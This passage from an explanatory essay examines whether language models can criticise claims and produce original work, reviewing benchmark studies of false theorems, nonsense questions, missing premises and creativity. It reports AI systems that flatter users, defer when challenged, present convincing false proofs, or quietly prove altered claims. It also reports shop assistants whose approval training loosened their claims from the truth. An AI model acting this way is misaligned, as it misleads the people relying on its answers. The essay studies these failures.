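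This shows that the limit can move, but not that rewards alone can move it, because the teacher supplied some of what was missing. Cai and colleagues also cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning expanded the range of problems models could solve.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied which of a trained model's choices matter. They had a base model with 4 billion parameters write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but replaced its next token with the trained model's most probable token wherever the two differed. These replacements, at only about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the improvement from training. Just making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35%.

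| Share of problems solved | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Base model with about 4% of tokens replaced | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

The trained model lost its advantage at 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect. The combination solved more problems than the trained model, perhaps because it kept more of the base model's variety. Training had therefore produced useful choices whose value the trained model's own pass@256 understated. These choices were hard to imitate. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered its single-attempt score from 10.0% to 4.5%. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish that training creates reasoning paths the base model couldn't produce.

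*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) suggests that the label "reinforcement learning" does not settle whether training gives a model new capabilities. Rewards that only reweight a model's existing solutions make rare ones common. Rewards combined with search, interaction with an environment or new information can help a system find solutions that were previously out of reach. This distinction fits the evidence well. Short training runs on fixed sets of mathematics problems mostly improve reliability, but they are a poor guide to what larger systems with tools can discover.

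Improved reliability alone matters to the question of truth versus conformity. If a base model gives a correct solution only 2% of the time, training that makes it the usual answer moves the model away from what it learned was likely and towards what is right, even if the training teaches it nothing new.

### The charge against base models and finished systems

The charge of indifference to truth is correct about how base models learn, since the next-token loss contains no term for truth. But their answers still depend on the facts through the training texts, as their calibration on ordinary factual questions shows. The idea that the system deceives people about what it is doing hardly applies to a base model, which will continue a conspiracy theorist's post in the same way as an encyclopaedia article.

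Later training makes a chatbot more open to the charge of indifference to truth in some respects and less in others. Liang and colleagues' shop assistants are the closest match to Frankfurt's description, because training on approval made their claims less connected to what they treated as true. Training with verifiable rewards does the opposite where the checker is sound, because a persuasive wrong answer earns no reward. It is still unclear how far the resulting habits carry over to questions that no program can check.

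The accusation of hard bullshit is better directed at the companies that present a chatbot as a source of information. A person who makes a claim can be held responsible for its truth. Bender and colleagues ask whether the organisation behind a chatbot accepts that responsibility for the chatbot's claims, a question that doesn't depend on what a network represents internally.

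## Whether a language model can think critically

Checking a claim before repeating it helps only if the model can reject the claim. A model that approved whatever most people say would approve the myth that goldfish have a memory of only a few seconds. So it matters whether a model that learned from common judgments can also find fault with them.

### What critical thinking requires

Critical thinking here means noticing that a question rests on a false or missing premise, resisting a tempting but wrong answer, weighing the evidence on a question where most people have already made up their minds, and revising one's own conclusion after finding a mistake in it.

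A model gives better evidence of critical thinking when it finds a fault that nobody has written about, such as one an experimenter has just put into a problem, than when it recites known criticisms. A chatbot that denies that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis may only be repeating one of the many articles that debunk the myth. A good test needs sound questions as well as faulty ones, because a program that replied "That's wrong" to everything would catch every false claim but reject every true one.

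### The argument that a text predictor can't criticise

The case against critical thinking in language models has three premises:

1. Next-token training produces a model that reproduces the judgments common in its training texts.
2. Rejecting a common judgment requires a standard that is independent of it.
3. Any standard the model could use comes from the same texts.

If all three hold, the model has no grounds for rejecting a popular claim, and when it rejects one, it is either repeating a critic or making a lucky mistake.

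Premise 1 is only roughly true. The model learns what follows in each context, and some of those contexts are referee reports, court judgments and threads where programmers look for a bug. To predict a referee's comments on a new manuscript, a model sometimes has to find the error in it. Training therefore rewards learning how to criticise, but it doesn't reward criticising in every context, because the model must also predict what credulous writers say.

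Premise 3 is true of a base model, but a standard learned from the same texts as a popular claim can still show that the claim is wrong. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs b dollars, then b + (b + 1) = 1.10, so the ball costs 5 cents. Someone who had learned arithmetic entirely from people who say "10 cents" could still work out that this answer is wrong. Human critics are in the same position, since they also learned logic and arithmetic from other people.

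The argument does identify a real limit, because some popular claims can't be refuted by reasoning from existing texts. Checking them requires new observations. A model trained on the texts available in 1600 could have found errors in an astronomer's calculations, but it couldn't have made observations with a telescope.

For everything else, the argument doesn't settle whether a model gives the popular answer or applies the general method when the two conflict, so this has to be tested.

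### Popper and Deutsch on criticism

The philosopher Karl Popper held that observations can never prove a general theory but can refute one. In his view, knowledge therefore grows when people make guesses, or conjectures, and then try hard to refute them. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, applies this to all thinking. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that science is "not about extracting theories from data". He says it starts from a problem, and people guess at explanations, criticise them and test them.

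Next-token training looks like extracting patterns from data, so on this view it seems to be the wrong kind of process. According to Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Deutsch made the point in a talk that progress in AI is not progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). *David Deutsch*, You On AI's introduction to his ideas, applies this to language models, which it describes as producing fluent text without criticising it as they go.

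That is a fair description of a base model with ordinary sampling. It fits badly when a system writes several proofs, runs each through a proof checker and discards the ones that fail, which is close to literal conjecture and refutation. Popper's account also doesn't restrict where guesses come from, so they can come from a text predictor, provided that something then criticises them properly.

Deutsch also requires a general intelligence to choose its own problems. He says that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations, not turning prompts into output, and that we recognise general intelligence in people through their stories. At a meeting that SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* dates to 24 September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked him about a hypothetical GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity and could explain why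 it had picked that problem and how it had solved it. According to The Decoder, Deutsch accepted that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. So he doesn't seem to rule out every possible language model in advance. A system can find the mistake in a problem that somebody else chose, so the requirement to choose problems concerns general intelligence more than critical thinking.

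### Tempting answers during pretraining

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested base models directly. They used the developers' released checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training, from the OLMo3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion) families. They left out mid-training and everything after it, so the results reflect general pretraining alone.

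Each of their six tests sets a shallow pattern against an answer that requires more thought.

| Test | What the prompt contains | Tempting answer | Answer counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | Texts with swapped labels, so that "a great movie" is "Negative" | The usual label | The swapped label |
| Repeated answers | Algebra problems that all have the answer 83 | 83 | 16, the solution of the new problem |
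| Successive answers | Sums whose answers happen to run 1, 2, 3 and so on | The next number | The correct sum |
| Surprising truths | Obviously true or false claims, then "Silver is a better conductor of electricity than copper" | False | True |
| Intuitive answers | The bat-and-ball puzzle or one of two similar ones | 10 cents | 5 cents |
| Personas | About 100 unremarkable facts about an unnamed person, such as the name of his dog | None fixed | Facts about that person that the prompt leaves out, such as his doctor's name |

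In all but the persona test, the researchers compared the probabilities of fixed answers, so the models had no chance to reason in writing.

In "answer+1", a version of the successive-answers test that puts 32 solved sums before the question, OLMo3-32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues found such jumps in all six tests and call them mode-hopping. In the persona test, the same model recognised Adolf Hitler about 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens onwards, but its accuracy on follow-up questions about him swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints.

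The 32 examples fit two rules equally well, "give the correct answer" and "count up by one", and the test measures which rule the model applies. A score of 0% therefore doesn't mean that the model could no longer add and subtract. Counting up is a reasonable prediction, because a page whose answers run from 1 to 32 may well continue with 33.

The tests also differ in how relevant they are to critical thinking. With flipped labels, the "intelligent" response is to call a good review negative, which shows that a model will drop a familiar judgment but not that it favours true answers. The puzzles and the surprising truths are more relevant. Wen and colleagues made 200 versions of each puzzle with different numbers, so a memorised "5 cents" wouldn't help, although a model could have learned the method from web pages that explain the puzzle. OLMo3-32B began to switch between intuitive and correct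 answers only after a lot of training. The 7-billion-parameter model mostly kept giving the intuitive answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle and to one about a pond plant that doubles in area every day.

The models also switched between what is true and what sounds true on the surprising truths and common misconceptions, and they did not improve steadily with more pretraining. Still, these results count against the in-principle argument, because the models were trained only on next-token prediction, and at some checkpoints the larger ones favoured the worked-out answer over the tempting one.

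### Why the models switched

Wen and colleagues think mechanisms inside the network compete for limited capacity. Simple pattern-matching develops early in training, and more general mechanisms develop later. The texts in each stretch of training may determine which prevails.

They tested several other explanations. The models' scores were stable on ten ordinary datasets, which counts against the idea that all scores are noisy. The difference between the probabilities of the right answer and its rival also jumped, which counts against the idea that accuracy exaggerated small changes by flipping from wrong to right when one probability passed the other. Too little training can't be the reason either, because the models had seen 9 to 90 times as much text as a standard rule recommends for their size.

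The remaining possible cause was instability in the training procedure. The researchers trained one checkpoint for a single further step, with various batch sizes and learning rates, and its answers hardly changed. This rules out fluctuation from one update to the next, but not a slower drift, since many updates separate checkpoints 20 billion tokens apart. Averaging the parameters of five checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them.

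The best support for their explanation comes from an experiment in which they continued training OLMo3-32B from one checkpoint on selected texts. These resembled stretches of training text that had favoured either the correct sums or the counting pattern in the original run. Each selection steadied the "answer+1" score in the expected direction, while the score kept jumping with randomly chosen texts. The choice of training text therefore affects the score, at least on this test, but it is still a conjecture that this happens because mechanisms compete for capacity.

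"Hopping" also suggests a single switch between parroting and thinking, which the data don't support. When the researchers flipped the labels on two collections of film reviews, scores on the two correlated at only 0.43 across checkpoints. The correlation between judging sentiment and judging topic was near zero, so a checkpoint that avoids parroting in one task can still parrot in another.

Larger models chose the right answer more often and behaved more uniformly across datasets. But the advantage disappeared when Wen and colleagues compared models after equal amounts of computation instead of equal amounts of text. A larger model uses more computation per token, so its better results may come from the extra computation rather than from size itself.

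These differences can persist through later training. A checkpoint saved after 4.5 trillion tokens did better on the six tests than one saved after 4.9 trillion. After identical training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%.

### Questions with a missing premise

Finished models face a more familiar form of the problem when a user asks a question that has no answer. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) say in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* that a model with critical thinking skills should quickly notice that information is missing, then ask for it or say that it can't proceed. They took 582 school mathematics problems and removed one necessary number from each, so that a problem might ask how far a runner goes in a week without giving the length of a sprint. They also gave the models the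 original problems, which shows whether a model declines to answer only when information is missing or also when the problem can be solved.

| Model | Trained to reason at length | Declined faulty problems | Declined sound problems | Tokens per faulty problem | Tokens per sound problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 46.9% | 0.5% | 202 | 212 |
| Gemini 1.5 | No | 54.5% | 0.5% | 103 | 156 |
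| o1 | Yes | 55.7% | 0.3% | 838 | 348 |
| o3-mini | Yes | 23.7% | 1.4% | 1,516 | 384 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 16.5% | 0.2% | 3,246 | 1,226 |

All five models could tell the two kinds of problem apart to some extent, but reasoning at length mostly didn't help. DeepSeek-R1 wrote more than twice as much about the faulty problems as about the sound ones, but still answered most of the faulty ones. When asked only "What is the value of a?", it reasoned for several minutes and answered 2.

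DeepSeek-R1 usually noticed the gap but did not act on it. In 95.5% of its attempts at the faulty problems, it expressed doubt in its written reasoning that the problem could be solved, on average at about the second step. It then went back over the question, guessed at what the user might have meant, and gave an answer anyway.

Fan and colleagues suspect the cause is reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. If every training problem has an answer, a model never earns a reward for saying there is none. This is plausible, but they tested only how the habit spreads. After they trained a small ordinary model on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to unsolvable formulas, it also wrote much longer answers and declined fewer faulty problems.

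Those faults were artificial, and the models tested are now old. In *Soohak*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) used real mistakes. While collecting new problems from mathematicians and students, they set aside 99 that turned out to be contradictory, incomplete or without a unique answer. No model found the flaw more than half the time. GLM-5, an open Chinese model, did best at 49.5%, while GPT-5 scored 43.1% and Qwen3-235B 2.7%. But GLM-5 solved only 9.6% of the hardest valid problems, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 30.4%. Evidently, the model that is best at solving problems isn't always the best at finding flaws in them.

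### Nonsense questions and the habit of refusing

Peter Gostev's BullshitBench has 100 questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics that use real technical terms but make no sense. Three language models grade each reply as clear pushback, partial recognition or acceptance of the nonsense. Arena, a platform that compares AI models, reported early in 2026 that clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91% across 88 model configurations. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, and the best OpenAI and Google models each scored 48%. In May, Gostev's project page, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*, added a chat version of GPT-5.5, which clearly rejected 34 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27.

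Longer reasoning didn't reliably help here either, and it made the results worse in several model families. Arena offers much the same explanation as Fan and colleagues, that training in reasoning teaches a model to solve whatever it is given. Arena also notes that neither size nor reasoning explains Anthropic's lead, so detection seems to depend on how a developer trains a model.

However, all 100 questions in the test are nonsense, so a model that dismissed every question would get a perfect score. An independent critique, Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, argues that the scoring confuses the ability to detect nonsense with a style of refusing to engage. A model that explains what is wrong with a question and then tries to help may rank below one that only rejects it. The highest-scoring model is also one of the three graders. The large differences between models probably reflect something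 real, but they aren't a pure measure of critical thinking.

### False theorems

Mathematics offers cleaner tests because a false theorem is false whatever the style of the reply. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) had a language model turn problems from 2025 competitions into plausible false statements. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist then revised them, leaving 501. For example, one problem originally asked for the difference between two areas, and the altered version asked for a proof that the difference equals a particular wrong number.

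GPT-5 produced a "proof" of the false statement in 28.5% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 33.1% and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 70.1%. Models usually accepted false statements more often when the problem was too hard for them. On problems that required a proof, GPT-5 accepted the false version 20.8% of the time when it could solve the original and 47.2% of the time when it couldn't. This kind of critical thinking therefore depends partly on knowledge of the subject, as it does in people.

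Petrov and colleagues attribute this failure to sycophancy. As evidence, they report that when they asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, to prove the opposite of each false statement, it tried 97.7% of the time. This shows that the instruction determined which side the model argued for, but not that the model could identify which side was right.

A newer test suggests rapid progress. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes BrokenArXiv, in which models are asked to prove claims that newly published papers have refuted, including disproved conjectures. The models can run calculations but have no internet access. They get 3 points for saying that the claim is false, 2 for saying that they can't prove it or have changed it, 1 for proving a slightly different claim without saying so and 0 for claiming to have proved the original. A model that always said it couldn't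 prove the claim would therefore score 66.7%.

On the October 2026 questions, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 80.2% and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 77.8%. The open model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 58.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 39.8%, so both would have done better by declining every time. Gemini is another example of a model that is good at solving problems but poor at criticism, since it scored slightly higher than Opus on research questions with a definite answer, 83.0% to 79.8%.

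GPT-6 Astra did not claim to have proved a false statement in any of its 168 responses to the August questions. In 77 it identified the statement as false, and in the other 91 it said that it couldn't find a proof. Only the 77 show that it detected the error, since an honest solver could also fail to prove a true statement. Those 77 are impressive because the refutations were so new that the model is unlikely to have been reciting a criticism it had read. Some of the claims were also conjectures, which specialists often expect to be true. BrokenArXiv is therefore one of the few tests that come close to measuring whether a model can weigh evidence against informed opinion.

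These finished systems have had extensive later training, but they show that a system that began as a text predictor can reject a claim without existing criticism to copy.

### Errors in a model's own work

Testing whether a model can revise its own conclusions is harder, because a model that changes its answer may only be deferring to the user. Chat models often did this when users asked "Are you sure?" A model that can correct itself changes its wrong answers more readily than its right ones.

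Models tend to be somewhat more lenient with their own work. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own. Petrov and colleagues asked models to invent a theorem, replaced each reply with a false theorem, and then asked for a proof. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B were hardly affected, but the weaker models accepted the false theorem more often than when the user supplied it, by up to 15.6 percentage points.

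Asking models to check their work helped to some extent. Without any special procedure, Qwen3-4B "proved" 55.5% of the false theorems.

| Procedure for Qwen3-4B | False theorems "proved" |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 55.5% |
| Told to check the statement before proving it | 43.7% |
| Repeatedly checks and revises its own solution | 43.1% |
| Repeatedly checks and revises, with a warning about false statements | 32.1% |

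The one-sentence instruction to check first had its largest effect on DeepSeek-V3.1, whose rate fell by 34.4 points. Such a large drop suggests that the model could often find the fault but didn't check for it without being told to. Similarly, DeepSeek-R1 identified missing premises but carried on anyway.

Choosing among several attempts worked less well. Petrov and colleagues had each model write four solutions and judge them itself in a knockout tournament. The rate fell by only 5.3 points for Qwen3-4B and 8.4 for Qwen3-235B. Often at least one of the four solutions was honest, but the model chose a convincing false proof instead. Selecting solutions by the model's own confidence ratings had little effect in most cases. So the weakness that led a model to make an error can also affect how it judges its own work.

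Written reasoning makes self-correction possible because the model can return to an earlier step. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, it can write down 10 cents, add up the prices, get $1.20 instead of $1.10, and start again. But a model can also use these steps to try to make a bad premise work, as happened with the problems that lacked a number. Whether reasoning makes a model more critical depends on whether its training or instructions direct it to examine the question as well as the answer.

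Stronger models seem better at recognising when their work is doubtful. GPT-6 Astra gave 13 wrong answers to the research questions that had a definite answer, and it labelled all 13 as guesses. These labels would be less useful if it also applied them to many of its correct answers.

An outside check avoids relying on the model's opinion of itself. Dekoninck and colleagues also asked models for proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can verify every step. Opus 5.5 led with 47.2%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol with 35.8%. A faulty proof in Lean produces an error message, however persuasive it would have been in English. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant.

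## Whether a language model can be original

A model that finds a mistake nobody has pointed out has written something new. Random letters can be new too, so "original" here means both new and valuable.

In the Divergent Association Task, a common creativity test, people list words that are as unrelated to one another as possible, and the score depends on how far apart the words are in meaning. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) shows that random words can score about as well as strong language models, because the test measures only novelty. The paper proposes a version that also measures whether the words suit a context.

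"New" is ambiguous as well. A schoolgirl who works out for herself why the angles of a triangle add up to 180° has an idea that is new to her but not to the world. The philosopher Margaret Boden, who drew this distinction, also divided creativity into three kinds. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) use this division to design tests for language models in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as in the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within a set of rules, such as a new chess opening. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, as mathematicians did when they dropped Euclid's axiom about parallel lines and got new geometries.

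Several authors argue that a system trained on existing text can't be original, or can be so only up to a fixed limit.

### A ceiling of 0.25

David Cropley, who studies creativity at the University of South Australia, derives a limit from the way models choose words. Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, describes the argument. A creative product has to be both effective and novel, so Cropley scores each from 0 to 1 and multiplies the two. After "The cat sat on the", the word "mat" is effective because it fits, but everyone expects it. "Red wrench" is unexpected but makes little sense. Cropley therefore treats effectiveness as the probability p of the word, and novelty as whatever is left over:

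creativity = effectiveness × novelty = p × (1 − p)

The product p(1 − p) is 0 when p is 0 or 1. Its slope, 1 − 2p, is zero at p = 0.5, where the product reaches its maximum of 0.25. Cropley places that score at the boundary between amateur and professional creativity, and concludes that models of the current design can never reach professional standards.

The algebra is correct, but the ceiling comes from the assumption that effectiveness and novelty add up to 1, not from anything about language models. Any two positive numbers that add up to 1 have a product of at most 0.25, so a great novelist's words couldn't score above 0.25 by the same formula either. Cropley allows human creators to combine high effectiveness with high novelty, and therefore measures people and models on different scales.

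The formula also equates value with conformity. If a model gives the goldfish myth a probability of 0.7, the myth counts as a more effective answer than the truth. If a base model solves a hard problem in only 2% of attempts, the correct solution is completely effective, but the formula would give it a score of about 0.02 because it rules out answers that are both improbable and effective.

Another weak step is to infer that a text's ideas are unoriginal because its words are predictable. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9 given the ones before it. Every token is predictable and scores only 0.09. But the probability of the whole text is 0.9^1000, or about 10^−46, so the model is very unlikely ever to write it again. Most texts like this differ from existing ones only in wording, but some don't, because a series of obvious steps can lead to a conclusion that nobody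 has reached. Unusual words can also express a familiar idea.

Other measures of novelty have their own gaps. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) compares several, including ones based on the probability of each token, web searches for reused phrases, and common sentence patterns. A familiar idea in fresh wording could score as novel on all three.

Dolan mentions some of the argument's simplifications, including the linear relation between novelty and effectiveness. The better evidence for Cropley's view comes from experimental studies that Cropley cites, in which AI-written stories and solutions ranked around the 40th to 50th percentile of human work. This result is fair for the systems tested, but it doesn't establish a limit for later ones.

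### The Novelty Horizon

*The Novelty Horizon, H_N* (Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua, 2026) argues that a language model can only interpolate, which means filling the gaps between its training examples. According to the paper, a model can't reliably do a task that requires an output outside the range of its training data, causal reasoning that it hasn't picked up from text, or information newer than the training data.

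A model can produce text unlike anything in its training data. Softmax never outputs a probability of exactly zero, so a model gives some probability to every string it has room to write, including a proof of any theorem if the proof is short enough. This is a very weak kind of possibility, since random typing could also produce any of these strings. The size of the probability matters more. If a correct proof has a probability of one in a thousand, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of producing it at least once. If the probability is 10^−46, no feasible search is likely to find it. Even a proof that turns up is useless unless something can distinguish it from the failed attempts.

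Kimuya and colleagues are concerned with reliability, so full coverage of all strings doesn't refute them. But their dividing line can exclude a point even when its input lies between those of two training examples. They represent the training examples as points in a space and draw the line at the convex hull, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Suppose a learner has seen three numbers with their squares, (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9). The convex hull is a thin triangle. The point (4, 16) is outside it, but so is (1.5, 2.25), because at 1.5 the triangle covers only the values from 2.5 to 3.

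A learner that has found the rule y = x² gets both points right, and one that averages neighbouring examples gets both wrong. The hull doesn't distinguish these learners, because they differ in whether training found the rule. Training sometimes does find the rule, as when GPT-3.5 learned the function x + 883 from pairs of numbers. Whether a text falls inside the hull also depends on how one turns texts into points, which the definition leaves open.

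The condition about causal reasoning is nearly circular, because a model can't use a causal structure it hasn't learned. Whether predicting text teaches such structures has to be tested case by case. Training failed to teach Newton's laws to the transformer that predicted planets' paths.

Kimuya and colleagues are right that a model can't know the result of a measurement made after its training ended, unless somebody supplies it. However, they apply the same condition to theories that first appear after training. That would mean a model could never produce a new theorem, even one whose proof uses only methods from the training texts.

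In their experiment, they measured voltage and current in a short-circuited electrical circuit with diodes, and had a language model write programs to generate similar data. The generated data followed Ohm's law to within about 5 × 10^−17 ohms, about the size of a computer's rounding errors, while the real data deviated from the law by about 6 × 10^−3 ohms. Even when the model received the full experimental procedure, all the voltages it generated stayed below 0.3 volts, so they missed the range in which the diodes take effect.

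Data generated by a language model shouldn't be treated as evidence. But a physicist without instruments could only invent readings too, even if the noise looked more realistic, so a model's inability to report real measurements doesn't show that it can't have new ideas.

### Can computation create information?

The last of these arguments is more general. A model's output is the result of a computation on its training texts, with some random numbers added during sampling. According to a theorem called the data processing inequality, no computation can increase the information that data contain about their source. If X is the training text, W is the world it describes, and Y is anything computed from X, then

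I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I is the amount of information that one thing provides about the other. On this argument, a model can only rearrange what people have already written.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) accepts the theorem but points out that it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. For such an observer, the axioms of arithmetic already contain everything that follows from them, so a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture adds no information either. The paper's main example is AlphaZero, a program that learned from the rules alone to play chess better than any human. By the classical measures it learned almost nothing, although its network stores megabytes of knowledge about the game.

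They propose a measure for observers with limited computing power. Among all the programs P that run within a given time limit, take the one that minimises

(length of P in bits) + (average of log₂ 1/P(X))

The second term is the number of bits it takes to encode the data X with the program's help, and it measures what still looks random. The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the data, meaning the structure that the observer can learn from them. A sequence such as 010101… has little epiplexity and little apparent randomness. The output of a good random number generator has almost no epiplexity, because no fast program can find a pattern in it.

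Finzi and colleagues tested whether computation can create structure using cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule updates each cell based on its colour and its two neighbours' colours. There are only 256 such rules, so stating one takes 8 bits. The researchers started with random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained networks to predict the result.

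| Rule | How the network's loss changed | Structure learned |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Fell quickly, then levelled off | Little |
| 30 | Made no progress | Almost none |
| 54 | Kept falling slowly | A lot |

Rule 54 produces shapes that move and collide. The rule and the random starting row contain no description of these shapes, but a network that can't simulate all 48 steps has to learn about them.

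A model trained on next-token prediction can learn to do something that the process behind its texts never does. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues wrote a program that generates sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities. They showed a network the table with some entries missing, followed by a sequence. To predict well, the network had to estimate the missing entries from the symbols so far, and it learned to do this, which the program never does. The result is evidence against the common inference that a model can't learn anything beyond the process that produced its texts because the loss is lowest when it matches their distribution. It also supports Yudkowsky's point that predicting a text can be harder than writing it.

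A predictor can therefore acquire skills that its sources didn't use. This doesn't guarantee valuable ideas. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures the amount of structure, not its usefulness for any particular task. The inequality also still applies to facts that the texts leave open, such as a little-known clerk's birthday, which a model won't discover however long it computes.

### Four tests with checkable novelty

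Next-token training may be a poor way to achieve originality, even if originality is possible. This is hard to test with ordinary text, because nobody can easily check whether a corpus of trillions of tokens already contains an idea in other words. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore wrote their own small training sets so they could check every output.

| Task | What each training example contains | Kind of creativity it imitates |
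|---|---|---|
| Sibling discovery | Two children and then their shared parent, from a hidden network | Combinational |
| Triangle discovery | Three points that are all connected in a hidden network | Combinational |
| Circle construction | Links in scrambled order that form a ring | Exploratory |
| Line construction | Links in scrambled order that form a chain | Exploratory |

The model has to produce more examples of the same kind. Its score is the share of its outputs that are valid, absent from the training data and distinct from one another. Suppose 100 outputs include 50 copies of training examples, 20 invalid ones and 30 that are valid and new. If only 15 of those 30 are distinct, the score is 15%.

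In sibling discovery, the easiest way to produce a valid triple is to choose the parent first and then name two of its children, even though the parent comes last in the triple. Similarly, whoever makes up the joke about spies has to think of "sneakers" first, although the word comes last.

Next-token training gives the model little reason to learn this method. When it has to predict the parent, it already has both children in its context, so it only has to name the parent they share. Once it has learned this shortcut, predicting the parent no longer teaches it to plan ahead. It then has to predict the second child from the first by learning each pair of siblings separately. With 100 parents who have 10 children each, there are 1,000 parent-child links but 9,000 ordered pairs of siblings. The model therefore needs much more data, and without enough it tends to repeat the examples it has seen.

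Bachmann and Nagarajan described this kind of shortcut in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024). They named it after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. In their task, several paths lead outwards from a central point, and the model has to write down the path to a given end point. Only the first step requires looking ahead, because after it there is just one way to continue. During training the model always receives the correct earlier steps, so it learns the easy later steps but not how to choose the first.

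Writing the path backwards solves that problem. Putting the parent first should also make sibling discovery easier. But no reordering helps with triangles, circles and lines, because every part depends on all the others.

Nagarajan and colleagues compared next-token training with methods that predict several tokens together. In teacherless training, the model predicts all the tokens of an example at once without seeing the earlier ones, so it can't use the shortcut. They trained Gemma, an open model with 2 billion parameters, on a mixture of teacherless training and next-token prediction. Its scores rose on all four tasks, and nearly fivefold on the sibling and triangle tasks. It also copied far fewer training examples.

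Teacherless training helped models of about 90 million parameters much less or not at all. But a diffusion model of that size, which starts with completely masked text and fills it in over several rounds, scored up to five times as high as one trained to predict the next token.

These results show that next-token training is inefficient for such tasks, not that it makes them impossible. Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to narrow with more training data. When they tested multi-token training on news summaries, it made the larger models' output only slightly more varied at the same quality. The novelty they measured is also modest, since a new triple from a known network isn't a new kind of thing.

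The tests also didn't let a model make notes first. A model that wrote down "sneakers" before composing the question could work in the right order. Nagarajan and colleagues doubt this is always practical, because a model might have to write out a huge number of candidates before finding a good one.

### Adding randomness before the first word

Ordinary sampling introduces randomness one token at a time. If the punchline of a joke isn't fixed before the first word, the model has to calculate that word's probability across every joke it might produce. Nagarajan and colleagues tried making the random choice earlier, using a method they call seed-conditioning. They put a meaningless string of characters in front of each training example and gave the trained model new random strings at test time.

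Although the strings had no connection with the examples that followed them, the models produced varied and original outputs when they always chose the most probable token. Longer strings worked better. Without the strings, Gemma produced almost nothing original at any temperature tested, because it kept giving the same few outputs.

Nagarajan and colleagues say they don't understand why meaningless random strings help. One speculative explanation is that each string commits the model to a single plan at the start. The strings made outputs more varied but did not reduce copying. For the small GPT-2 model, their advantage over ordinary sampling on the sibling and triangle tasks also depended on a common default setting that limits sampling to the most probable tokens. It is unknown whether the method works for realistic text.

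### Why chatbots give similar answers

Repetition also occurs in finished chatbots. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They used a program to turn the answers into vectors and scored the similarity of each pair, with 1 meaning that the two vectors point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced identical mottos for a social media page.

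Answers to different requests had a similarity of about 0.1, but that baseline is too low, because two answers to the same request share a subject and a format even if their ideas differ. So *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Much of the measured similarity, but not all of it, therefore comes from answering the same request.

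Jiang and colleagues reported that the metaphors for time formed two main groups, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the metaphors from 43 of the original models, 90.2% of the answers used a river and 3.3% used weaving. Among answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% used a river. These results correct the report of two main groups, but the answers look even more concentrated than if they were split equally between two metaphors.

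People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may only be reproducing the proportions in human writing, which next-token training rewards. Or they may be exaggerating those proportions. Neither study has the answers from people needed to tell which. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online, but suspected that AI had written most of what they received.

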